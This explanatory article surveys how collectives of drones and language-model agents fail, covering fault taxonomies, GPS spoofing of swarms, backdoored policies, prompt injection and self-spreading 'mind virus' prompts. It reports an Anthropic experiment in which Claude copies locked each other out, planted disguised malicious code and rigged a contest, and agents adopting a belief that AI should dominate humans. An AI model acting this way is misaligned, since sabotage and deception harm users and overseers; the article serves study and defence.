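# How Collectives of Autonomous Agents Fail: Compromised Agents, Broken Links, Conflicting Information and Mission Failure

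## What is an autonomous agent collective, and what counts as its failure?

An autonomous agent collective is a group of machines or programs that share a mission and coordinate mainly with one another. A human usually sets the mission, but no person or central computer directs each step. Roboticists call large groups of simple robots swarms. In computing, a growing number of collectives consist of language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose actions, use tools and exchange messages. Much of the engineering interest in collectives comes from the expectation that a group without a centre will survive the loss of some of its members. Whether it does depends on what goes wrong and on what counts as failure.

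### Search drones and language-model agents

Twenty drones might search a flooded valley for survivors. Most fly a search pattern, two hover as relays so that messages can cross the valley, and a few carry supplies to any survivors found. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) also divides a robot swarm into search, relay and response roles, which its control policy reassigns when some robots fail. Each drone in the valley sees only the ground below its own camera, and its only information about a distant drone's position comes from the last message that got through. A drone that finds someone on a roof has to decide whether to stay or move on before the news reaches the far side of the valley.

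A team of language-model agents could plan relief for the same flood. One agent reads road reports, another matches hospital requests to stocks, and a third books lorries. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a call for proposals from the US defence research agency, sketches how such a team might divide its work without a planner. A user gives the mission to whichever agents are within reach. An agent with no relevant skill forwards the mission unchanged. An agent that can do part of it bids for that part and broadcasts the remainder, and an agent that can do everything still outstanding volunteers for all of it. If an agent later fails, the others auction its task again and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. DARPA offers the scheme as an illustration of the problem, and a naive version would need many rounds of messages.

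The two teams have no hardware in common, but they work under the same conditions. Each agent observes part of the situation and bases its decisions on that part. It communicates with only some of the others, an assumption that DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026) makes explicit. No agent has a synchronised picture of the world. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026), a position paper on military drone teams, argues that coherent team behaviour therefore comes from local decisions that happen to be compatible, since no agent ever reconstructs the global state.

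Drone light shows fall outside the definition because, as TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* points out, they follow pre-programmed routes under central control. Most current teams of language-model agents are borderline at best because, according to DARPA, a central planner, a router or a hand-written script still governs them. Experiments on such teams can show how one agent misleads another, but they are weaker evidence of how a group behaves without central control.

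### Links, planners and agreement

The communication graph is a network whose nodes are the agents and whose edges are the links currently working between them. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) writes it as G[t] = (V, E[t]), where V is a fixed set of robots and E[t] is the set of links at time t. The links change over time because robots move and radio conditions vary. A message from one end of the valley to the other needs an unbroken chain of links. When no chain remains, the graph has split into groups that cannot reach each other, which engineers call a partition.

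An orchestrator is a central planner, human or machine, that assigns tasks to the agents and collects their results. In the graph, it is a hub that nearly everything passes through. A pure collective has no orchestrator, although some designs let the agents elect a temporary leader.

Without an orchestrator, the agents need another way to settle shared questions, such as which drone takes the northern sector or whether the search is over. Consensus is a process in which they exchange messages to reach the same value or decision. A sound procedure brings every working agent to the same decision, but that decision can still be wrong, as when twenty drones agree to search a sector that holds no survivors.

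Data fusion combines estimates from several agents into one estimate with a stated uncertainty. Suppose one drone reports a survivor 100 metres from a bridge with a standard error of 10 metres, and another reports 130 metres with a standard error of 20. If the two errors are independent, the usual method weights each report by the inverse of its squared standard error, so the first counts four times as much as the second. The result is 106 metres with a standard error of about 9, which is smaller than that of either report. This gain in precision depends on both drones reporting their standard errors accurately.

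### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault in computing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time before it produces an error, and many errors never reach the outside of the system.

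In the valley, a magnetised screw next to a drone's compass is a fault. It stays dormant while the drone steers by satellite and becomes active when the satellite signal is lost. The drone's position estimate is then 200 metres off, which is an error. If the drone reports a survivor in the wrong place, the drone's own service has failed.

Avižienis and colleagues treat every component as a system in its own right, so a drone's failure is a fault at the level of the team. The wrong entry in the team's map is a team error, which a second sighting may correct before anyone acts on it. If nobody corrects it and the supply drone flies to an empty roof, the team has failed in that part of its mission. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes this as a chain that can go on indefinitely: a fault becomes active and produces an error, the error propagates into a failure,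 and the failure causes a fault somewhere else.

The same scheme covers attacks. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one in. For a language-model agent, the external fault might be an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a road report. The vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

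### Crash, omission, Byzantine

Researchers in distributed computing classify faulty participants by what they can do to the others. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) lists four types of corruption in order of increasing severity. In the mildest, passive corruption, an adversary reads what a participant knows but does not change its behaviour. The other three types change what the rest of the group receives.

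A crash is the simplest kind of failure. The agent works correctly until it stops for good, like a drone whose battery runs out.

In an omission fault, the agent keeps running but some of its messages are lost. Decentralized Thoughts (2024), a blog on the theory of distributed systems, separates send omissions from receive omissions and notes that the affected agent does not detect the loss. A drone with a cracked antenna may therefore keep sending reports of survivors that no one receives, and nothing prompts it to resend them.

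A Byzantine agent may do anything. It can fall silent, lie, or tell one neighbour that a sector is clear and another that people are trapped there. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* assumes a strong form of this threat, in which Byzantine robots coordinate with each other, know the system's design in detail, send arbitrary messages and move however they like. Their only restriction is that they cannot invent extra identities, because a trusted authority issues those. Without that restriction, an attacker can run a Sybil attack, which *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) describes as one machine posing as many fictitious robots to gain outsize influence.

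A crash is an omission fault in which every message is lost from some moment on, and omission is one of the many things a Byzantine agent may do. A lower bound that holds for crashes therefore also holds for omission and Byzantine faults, as Decentralized Thoughts' *Crash Omission Byzantine* (2021) notes. A method that tolerates Byzantine agents also tolerates crashed ones, but it usually needs more resources than a method that handles only crashes.

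This order ranks the damage that an agent can do through messages, and physical damage can follow a different order. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examines the possible faults of a robot in a wireless swarm and judges total breakdown the least serious for the group, since the other robots steer around the broken one. A robot with dead motors and a working radio was worse, because the swarm stayed attached to it even though it sent no false information.

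### The five labels

In May 2026 DARPA briefed prospective bidders on a research programme for collectives without a central coordinator. A diagram on one slide in Jha (2026), *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, labels five problems without defining them: "Rogue", "Compromised", "Broken Link", "Conflicting Information" and "Mission Failure". The call for proposals that followed in June explains the difference between the first two. A rogue agent develops instrumental goals (goals it pursues as a means to something else) that conflict with the mission, while a compromised agent has an adversary behind it. The examples below are hypothetical and come from the two flood teams.

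| Label | What it names | Among search drones | Among language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agent | An agent pursues aims at odds with the mission, with no adversary in control | A drone that learned to maximise the area it covers flies past people who need help | The booking agent hoards lorries to protect its own success rate |
| Compromised agent | An adversary has influenced or taken over an agent's inputs, software or hardware | An intruder with a stolen key sends reports in a drone's name | Hidden text in a road report redirects the agent that reads it |
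| Broken link | Two agents can no longer exchange messages | A ridge or a jammer blocks the radio | A server outage cuts off one agent |
| Conflicting information | Reports disagree and cannot all be true | Two drones place the same survivor 300 metres apart | One agent lists a bridge as open, another as closed |
| Mission failure | The collective misses its objective | The team leaves survivors behind | The supplies go to the wrong town |

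"Rogue" and "compromised" describe a node of the communication graph, and "broken link" describes an edge. "Conflicting information" describes what the agents know, so in the terms of Avižienis and colleagues it is closer to an error than to a fault. All four are causes or conditions, while mission failure is an outcome of the whole group. A collective with a compromised member, two broken links and contradictory maps can still find everyone in the valley.

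The labels are also incomplete. None covers an agent that dies, although the call lists the loss and benign failure of agents alongside the other problems. "Broken link" doesn't specify the cause of the break. A thunderstorm and a jammer produce the same gap in the graph, but only the jammer can follow the team when it moves. The programme concentrates on attacks against the agents and the information they receive, and DARPA told bidders in its answers that attacks on the underlying network fall outside that focus.

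One of these conditions can easily cause another. Suppose a jammer cuts the link between two halves of the valley team. Each half keeps updating its own map, and when the link returns, the maps differ on which roofs still need supplies. As a result, two drones fly to the same roof and the next roof is missed. Conflicting information can also lead a single agent to produce false information. According to Jha, one weakness of current models is that their training encourages them to hallucinate, or confidently invent facts, when information is ambiguous or contradictory. An agent that receives two incompatible reports may therefore send out a third that matches neither.

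A neighbour that receives a false report cannot easily tell whether the sender is rogue, compromised or affected by a hardware fault such as a magnetised screw. DARPA asks bidders whether their defences depend on the source of an agent's failure. The Byzantine class includes failures from any source, because its definition assumes nothing about motive.

The outcome is harder to define than the conditions. Winfield and Nembrini observe that swarm robots often cannot know when their task is complete. Robots that gather pucks into a cluster may, if left running, scatter the pucks and gather them again elsewhere. Observers often define success in such work by choosing a statistical threshold. Partial results are also hard to classify, because a team that finds eighteen of twenty survivors has not clearly succeeded or failed. One practical measure is the mission success rate, the share of attempts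 in which the collective achieves its stated objective. DARPA's programme also measures the time a collective needs to regain its original rate after a disruption. Both measures depend on the stated objective being the right one. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failed even when it meets its specification, if the specification described the system's function badly.

A mission can also fail when every component works. Imani and Lan argue that small differences in what agents believe about who owns a task, or about what a teammate will do next, can lead to duplicated effort, gaps in coverage and unsafe proximity, even though each agent acts correctly given its own beliefs. They report no experiment, but the mechanism is simple. If two searchers each assume the other is covering the riverbank, neither will search it.

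### Why redundancy seemed to be enough

For a long time roboticists described swarms as robust almost by definition. *Past, Present, and Future of Swarm Robotics* (2021), a review of the field, states that the loss of some robots should not affect overall performance, because other members make up for it. Winfield and Nembrini attributed this robustness to a swarm having many interchangeable robots, each simple enough to be reliable, and no system-wide component whose breakdown would stop them all. They concluded that this tolerance "comes for free", without special effort by the designer.

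The arithmetic behind the intuition is short. If each of N robots fails with probability p, independently of the others, and a single survivor can do the job, then the reliability of the swarm is

R = 1 − p^N.

With ten robots and p = 0.1, the chance of losing the mission is one in ten billion. Winfield and Nembrini rejected this version as too generous, because swarm behaviour generally needs several robots at once. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, replaced it with a model in which at least k of the N robots must work:

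R = Σ (from i = k to N) C(N, i) (1 − p)^i p^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. Their own swarm needed five robots to move as a group. With k = 5 and the same p and N, the chance of failure rises to about one in 6,800, which most operators would still accept.

Both formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If there is also a one in a hundred chance that a faulty software update grounds all ten drones together, the risk of losing the mission is at least one in a hundred, and adding more drones with the same software would not reduce it. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables or misleads many agents at once. Swarms of identical robots are vulnerable to it because they share a design, even though they have no central part to break. Winfield and Nembrini confined their analysis to random hardware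 faults and set design errors aside as a separate and harder problem.

The formulas also assume that nobody chooses which robots fail. If two of the twenty drones in the valley break down at random, the chance that both are the relays is one in 190. An attacker who can identify the relays can disable both. According to Imani and Lan, much of the intuition in favour of decentralisation treats uncertainty as weakly correlated and non-strategic, so that mistakes average out over time. Small, plausible errors that an adversary introduces at the moment of a handover do not average out.

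The belief that swarms are automatically robust has weakened, even when there is no adversary. Bjerknes and Winfield set out to challenge it using deliberately damaged robots. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) says swarms have only "a degree of innate robustness" and treats active fault tolerance as essential for long-term autonomy.

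## How does a single agent fail, get compromised or go rogue?

A failed agent can stay active in its team, sending messages and holding tasks it no longer performs properly. Reliability formulas for swarms leave out this state because they count each robot as either working or lost. An agent can reach it through a benign failure, which involves no adversary, through compromise by an attacker, or by going rogue.

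### Total loss, partial loss and silent drift

The total loss of an agent is the easiest benign failure for a team to handle, provided the other agents notice it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) studied such losses in teams of drones collecting data from wireless sensors. The drones learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to favour those that earn more reward. The policy worked with varying numbers of drones and remained effective after some dropped out permanently mid-mission. Practising such losses during training did not consistently help, perhaps because training on many team sizes had already covered smaller teams.

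A partial loss is harder to notice than a total one. A drone with a weak motor still flies, and a language-model agent whose access to the hospital database has expired can still use its other tools. Teammates can take over a task once they know the agent responsible for it is gone, but they have little reason to check on an agent that still answers messages. A partly failed robot can therefore hold back a whole swarm. Winfield and Nembrini described this happening with a robot whose motors had failed but whose radio still worked.

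Sensor drift may show no outward sign, because the readings remain plausible and arrive at the normal rate even as they move away from the truth. Suppose a drone's compass has drifted by 5 degrees. After a kilometre of flight by compass alone, the drone is about 87 metres from its estimated position. It then reports a survivor with a standard error of 10 metres, while a second drone, whose position is correct, reports the same survivor with a standard error of 20 metres. Data fusion gives the faulty report four times the weight of the other, so the combined position is about 70 metres wrong, with a stated error of only 9 metres. The fusion formula works as intended, but the first drone's standard error covers only random scatter, not the drift.

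### How an attacker gets in

In *SoK*, a survey that later appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) classified attacks on learned policies by where the attacker intervenes. From 57 papers they derived five attack vectors. An attacker can alter what an agent observes, alter the action it has chosen, alter messages between agents, send harmful messages as a participant, or act in the shared environment so that untampered sensors give a misleading picture. The survey covers attacks on trained systems in operation, not tampering during training.

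Satellite-navigation spoofing attacks a drone's observations. A transmitter imitates the satellites' signals, and the receiver calculates a wrong position from them. As with the faulty compass, every component works but the position is wrong. A compass fault usually affects one drone, but a spoofer can mislead every receiver within range, so several drones may confirm one another's false positions.

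Small errors can be enough to mislead a learned policy. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams trained to earn a task reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. Their attacker adds an error δ to the observation s of each compromised agent, so that the policy receives

ŝ = s + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bound ε limits the change to about the size of ordinary sensor error. On several benchmarks, the attack raised the safety cost well above what earlier attacks had reached, while the task reward stayed close to normal. An operator who monitored only the reward would have thought the team was working normally.

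Zhu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the added safety cost, which grows with the square of the number of compromised agents but only in proportion to the size of the errors, ε. The actual cost may be well below this bound, partly because healthy agents can adjust their actions to offset some of the harm. The tests also favoured the attacker, who knew the global state and the team's algorithms.

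An attacker can also join the team under a forged identity, or impersonate an existing member by stealing its key. A digital signature confirms that the sender holds the right key, but not what the sender intends. In an open system, the attacker may not need to forge or steal anything. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, point out that an adversary can legitimately join a computing cluster as a worker, or drive its own vehicle among autonomous ones.

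An attacker who captures an agent's hardware can also gain its genuine identity. A captured drone may carry its keys, its software and the team's map. If the attacker relaunches it, they control its movements as well as its messages. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) argues that defences which filter out corrupted messages are insufficient in this case. The agent receives a sound plan but does something else, and the action itself causes the harm.

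Tampering can also happen before deployment. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) planted a hidden backdoor in one agent's policy. The agent behaved normally until another unit nearby made a particular sequence of movements. In the paper's two scenarios, a participant brings the compromised agent into the team, or a contractor plants the backdoor when the user outsources the training. In tests against three training algorithms in two simulated environments, the agent disrupted its team at a high rate once triggered, and performance without the trigger changed little. A trial run before the mission would therefore be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

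In prompt injection, an attacker can redirect a language-model agent by hiding instructions in a document, without any access to the agent's software or keys. Sun and Wang give this as an example of silent compromise. In the flood-relief team, the agent that reads road reports has to read text from strangers to do its job. The damage it could do if redirected depends on its permissions. It can mislead the other agents even if it can only summarise reports, and if it can also book lorries, it can send them to the wrong town itself.

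### One corrupted teammate

Li and colleagues tested a swarm of ten physical e-puck2 robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. One of the ten followed an adversarial policy instead. It had no access to the other robots' models and could not alter their observations directly, so it could influence them only through its own movements.

Each attack method ran ten times in the real arena. Under four rival methods, the nine honest robots gathered as usual while the adversary moved away, so the team lost only that one member. With the new method, one honest robot left the group and joined the adversary. The adversary's score, which rises with the distance between robots, was on average 5.43 higher than under the best rival method, a statistically significant difference. That figure compares two attacks and does not measure how much of its normal performance the swarm lost.

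The same method worked in simulated battles from the video game StarCraft II. In a scenario with ten units against eleven, the corrupted unit's movements split its own side into two groups, which reached the enemy at different times. The units then scattered their fire instead of concentrating it on one opponent at a time. In both settings, the attacker had access to the global state and the reward during training but not during the attack.

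Corrupting what one unit observes can have a similar effect. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this to one member of a five-unit StarCraft team without changing any unit's policy. The team's average reward and win rate over ten random seeds fell more than under a range of earlier attacks.

Attackers do not always gain much from choosing their target carefully. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) presents methods for choosing which agent to mislead, which messages to alter and when. These methods made attacks on communication more effective in half of the thirty simulated scenarios.

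The evidence for language-model teams is mixed. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) compromised one agent in teams of two to eight and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a safe system should refuse. Compromising one agent raised the rate by 14 to 32 percentage points, with an increase at every team size tested.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found much less damage in two survival exercises, in which a team ranks items by their usefulness to people stranded on the Moon or at sea. One member received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to sabotage the result, but the team's performance barely fell. The paper hypothesizes that discussion dilutes extreme opinions. This would also explain why these teams made poor use of their expert members.

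The position of the corrupted agent probably explains part of the difference. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, it was the "Solver" or "Synthesizer", names that suggest it produced much of the team's answer. In the survival exercises, every member contributed to a shared ranking. The tasks also differ. A group can average out one bad ranking, but a single harmful answer is enough for an attack to count as a success.

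### Drift from an assigned role

An agent can also stray from its task without being attacked. A language-model agent usually receives its role as text in its context, the material the model can use at each step. As messages, tool results and earlier decisions accumulate, the original assignment becomes a smaller part of that context. DARPA's call for proposals describes agents that perform well over short periods but lose coherence over repeated exchanges. It lists the difficulty of preserving relevant information in long contexts as one obstacle to long missions.

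In the flood-relief team, the agent that matches hospital requests to stocks might change its behaviour in steps small enough that each looks like good judgement. It might begin by querying doubtful requests, later start to correct them, and eventually decide on its own which hospitals deserve supplies.

Over a long mission, even a small risk per step adds up. If an agent leaves its role with probability q at each step and never returns, the chance that it is still in its role after n steps is

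(1 − q)^n.

If q, the chance of a departure at each step, is one in a thousand, an agent has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps without one and a less than 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000. DARPA's programme targets 1,000 steps in its second phase and 10,000 in its third, in both cases while an adversary manipulates the agents' context. To have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 steps, an agent would need a q of about 1 in 95,000. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats steps as independent. Each step of a real agent draws on text that earlier steps produced, so one departure can make the next more likely.

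Drift of this kind is different from the steady pursuit of a wrong aim. DARPA's call suggests a measure that separates the two by splitting an agent's error into squared bias and variance:

decoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the booking agent should reserve 100 lorries a day. If it reserves 90 on half the days and 110 on the other half, its bias is zero, its variance is 100 and its decoherence is 1. If it reserves 110 every day, its bias is 10, its variance is zero and its decoherence is 0. A monitor that relied on decoherence alone would miss the second case, in which the agent consistently reserves ten lorries too many.

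### Three agents with incompatible instructions

An agent may also cause harm by following an instruction too literally. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to buy shoes. The instruction doesn't mention size, budget or deadline, but any sensible buyer would consider them. When several agents share a system, an instruction may also omit that someone else has received a conflicting one.

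Anthropic tested that situation on its own Claude models after observing similar behaviour in real deployments. Each run placed three copies of the same model on separate virtual machines. Each copy had to migrate the same Python backend, on a fourth machine, to a different programming language from the others. The copies started out unaware of each other. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

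Anthropic sorted the results into four outcomes. A run ended by force when one agent locked the others out, for example by revoking their access. It ended in passivity when all agents but one refused to continue, and in a truce when all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled.

With every model, the agents were at first quick to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they responded with sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

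The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached an outcome within two hours.

Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, and in some runs they later reversed the lockout, so a high truce rate does not mean that the runs were peaceful. Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not by itself make agents more cooperative, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

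The truces also had a downside for users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their users' tasks. At most one of the three tasks could have succeeded anyway, because they were incompatible.

These agents are a borderline case of going rogue. They had no shared mission to betray, and the original conflict came from their assignments, but nobody had asked them to disable accounts or plant disguised code. The percentages come from three copies of one company's model on one task, so they are a poor guide to teams that mix different models.

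### The same symptom, different repairs

A drone in the valley might report that a roof is empty when a family is waiting on it. A repair that works for one cause of this false report can be useless for another.

| Cause | Repair that could work | Repair that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Benign failure: the camera has lost focus | Recalibrate or replace the camera | Revoking the drone's key, which also removes a working radio relay |
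| Compromise: an intruder controls the software | Revoke the key, install clean software and close the entry point | Recalibrating the camera |
| Rogue behaviour: a reward for area covered has taught the drone to fly past too quickly | Change the reward and retrain the policy | Sending another drone with the same policy |

One cause of failure can also lead to another. Imani and Lan argue that when an adversary biases the feedback agents learn from, learning can reinforce the error over time. An agent would then still have a faulty policy after the adversary was removed, and clean sensors alone would not correct it.

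Agents can misjudge one another in the same way. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents first mistook the effects of conflicting instructions for hostility and retaliated. In some runs, they escaped the conflict by recognising that the others had different orders. In many of these runs, they apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

Isolating the bad agent could protect the team temporarily, whatever the cause, but someone would still have to decide whether to recalibrate, reinstall or retrain it.

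Watching the team for longer does not always settle the matter. Sun and Wang analyse a centrally planned team in which a fixed, hidden group of agents can replace its planned actions with others. The planner sees the plan, the reward and the state of the world, but never the actions that the agents actually took. Let v\* be the best return that any policy could guarantee against the worst possible behaviour of the hidden group, and W(π_k) the return that the policy used in round k guarantees. Let m_k be that policy's expected return against the group's actual behaviour. Over K rounds,

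Σ (v\* − W(π_k)) = Σ (v\* − m_k) + Σ (m_k − W(π_k)).

The left side is the team's shortfall in security. The first sum on the right is its shortfall in actual results, which the planner can learn to reduce. The second sum measures how much worse the hidden agents could have behaved than they did, which the planner cannot observe. Sun and Wang construct two situations that produce identical records. In at least one of them, the security shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds even though the results shortfall is zero. Therefore, no algorithm can certify from such records alone that a team is secure against every possible attack.

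In the valley, a captured drone that has so far only missed a few roofs could leave the same record as a drone with a poor camera. The record would not show that the captured drone might later lead the supply drones astray. To tell the two apart, someone would have to inspect the drone itself, including its camera, software and keys.

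## How does trouble in one agent spread to others?

A faulty or captured agent can harm working teammates through its movements, its messages, or behavior that they copy. In these cases the trouble is contagious, because the second agent would have worked properly if the first one had. Agents can also fail together without anything passing between them, because they share a model, a signal or a design. The two situations can look identical to an operator who sees only that several agents failed at about the same time.

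### A false position moves the neighbours

Drones that fly as a group repeatedly broadcast their positions and steer by the positions they receive. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *SwarmFuzz*, studied a common type of control algorithm in which each drone's velocity combines three parts:

v = v_destination + v_avoidance + v_formation.

Here v_destination points to the goal, v_avoidance pushes the drone away from obstacles and close neighbours, and v_formation pulls it towards neighbours that are too far away. The terms often conflict, so designers tune the weights until the drones fly safely under normal conditions.

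A false position can upset that balance. In one simulated delivery, five drones approached an obstacle, and drone 5 was going to pass it on the right. The attacker fed false satellite positions to drone 4, which veered away. The formation rule then pulled drone 5 towards drone 4 more strongly than the avoidance rule pushed it away from the obstacle, and drone 5 crashed. Its own sensors and software had worked as designed. Drone 4, the only drone attacked, was not in the collision, which makes the cause hard to identify afterwards.

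The attack fails if the spoofing is too brief, because the victim still passes the obstacle on its original side, or too long, because the victim passes on the other side. SwarmFuzz, a fuzzer (a program that tries many inputs to find ones that make a system fail), searches for the durations in between. It picks an influential drone to spoof and a victim that flies close to the obstacle, then adjusts the start and length of the spoofing until the victim crashes or the search runs out of attempts.

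Yao and colleagues ran 100 simulated missions in each of six set-ups. Without an attack, none ended in a collision. SwarmFuzz found a successful attack in 48.8% of missions on average. That work covered one algorithm, Vicsek. A follow-up paper, *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026), introduced a second tool and added another algorithm, Olfati-Saber. The table gives the share of missions in which each tool found an attack that caused a crash.

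| Drones | False offset | Vicsek, 2023 tool | Vicsek, 2026 tool | Olfati-Saber, 2026 tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 21% | 28% | 61% |
| 5 | 10 m | 49% | 49% | 75% |
| 10 | 5 m | 36% | 42% | 87% |
| 10 | 10 m | 59% | 65% | 99% |
| 15 | 5 m | 54% | 83% | 97% |
| 15 | 10 m | 74% | 94% | 100% |
| Average | | 48.8% | 60.2% | 86.5% |

These percentages don't measure how often a real attacker would succeed. The simulated attacker knew the route, the obstacle's position and the control algorithm, and could spoof one drone without affecting the others. The spoofing changed position readings inside the simulator and involved no radio transmitter. However, the offsets were small enough to pass as ordinary satellite-navigation error, and most existing defences ignore errors of that size.

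Accidental errors of the same size are probably much less dangerous. With five drones and a 10-metre offset, a search that chose drones and timing at random found a crash in 8% of missions, compared with 49% for SwarmFuzz.

Larger swarms were more vulnerable, even though their extra drones were spares. A drone came within 4 metres of the obstacle in 20% of five-drone missions, 65% of ten-drone missions and 98% of fifteen-drone missions. The extra drones crowded the space around the obstacle.

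The original tool found no attacks against Olfati-Saber, but the later one found them in most missions. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a swarm is safe. Olfati-Saber also gives collision avoidance priority over formation, which changed how drones crashed but did not prevent crashes. Some drones stopped to avoid an obstacle and were trapped there until another drone hit them, and others collided with a teammate while steering around the obstacle.

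Agreement between the drones doesn't help either. As Yao and colleagues point out, Byzantine consensus methods deal with an agent that sends conflicting information to different neighbours. In this attack, every drone receives the same false position, so the drones already agree on it.

Experiments on real drones support the basic mechanism. In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) falsified the position that one robot reported and watched how another robot's collision-avoidance software reacted. They could make the second robot crash, steer it into an area they chose, or hold it in place. Their tool succeeded in 90 to 100% of cases with five false reports, and sometimes one was enough. They tested two further algorithms, first in simulation and then on a swarm of small Crazyflie drones.

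A drone with a camera could check whether its neighbour was where it claimed to be, but few drones can do this. Yeke and colleagues examined 32,190 flight logs from PX4, a widely used autopilot, and found that only 0.8% of the aircraft used vision sensors. They also describe a ripple effect, in which the victim's evasive move forces other robots to change course. In the flooded valley, one spoofed relay could so disturb even drones that never received its false position.

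### Messages that ask to be passed on

Among language-model agents, a message can spread like a computer worm if each recipient follows it and forwards it. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that research on this goes back at least to Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024), which studied self-perpetuating prompt injections. Several early attacks relied on a shared memory that stored incoming text word for word, so the software copied the message and no agent had to be persuaded to forward it.

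In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would spread an idea through ordinary conversation. They used a language model to write persuasive messages, kept the ones that spread best, and had the model revise those over several generations.

In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One had instructions to promote a belief and could only send direct messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. A harmless belief in the importance of whales spread through a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which began writing software to interpret whale calls. A belief that AI systems should dominate humans took hold in teams using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not in those using Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents often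 discussed converting or isolating teammates that had not adopted the belief, though seriously harmful actions were rare.

Both beliefs spread poorly when the infected agent could reach only one teammate, which would then have had to pass the message to the rest. To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs, exchange messages and then lose their context, so that an idea could survive only in the files an agent had written. Suppose an infected agent converts each new contact with probability p and meets k of them. It then infects kp agents on average, and the outbreak grows if

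kp > 1, or k > 1/p.

The value of p depended heavily on where an agent stored the message. Agents that had copied it into the file that supplied their standing instructions infected 55% of their contacts, so two contacts per agent would be enough for the infection to grow. Agents that had stored it in another file infected 17%, and growth would take six contacts per agent. These agents usually did not raise the subject at all.

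Messages also changed as they spread because agents tended to reword them. In some chains, agents lost the original belief but kept passing something on. A message about the rights of AI systems, for example, became just a practice of treating the next agent as a real mind. The messages that kept their content over many exchanges mostly included a request to copy the text exactly.

In these tests, a short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning it about self-spreading ideas made it almost completely immune to them. The warning still worked after the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the message from their own instructions.

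Ordinary working conditions also limited the spread. Agents with tasks to do spread the messages less, mainly because infected agents focused on their project files and did not pass the messages on. Agents were more suspicious when they believed they were talking over a social network. On a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, no message spread by text alone. A hybrid version that also used conventional malware had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash. Activity on the real Moltbook showed several attempts but no very successful outbreak.

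However, messages that asked for a specific action, such as creating a file or running a program, infected GPT-5.4 about as readily as the smaller Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. The researchers tuned their messages to only two models and did not explore agents with long histories. They also warn that an established outbreak would be hard to remove, because any agent left infected could reinfect the others after a reset.

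A warning may be less useful against a bias that no reader would notice. Subliminal prompting shifts a model's preferences with words or numbers that have no apparent connection to the preference. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a shift could pass from agent to agent by prompting one agent in a network of six. In both network layouts they tried, the bias weakened as it spread but remained detectable throughout the network. Anderson expects this kind of influence to be much harder to filter or monitor than an openly persuasive message, because the text contains nothing for a suspicious agent to object to.

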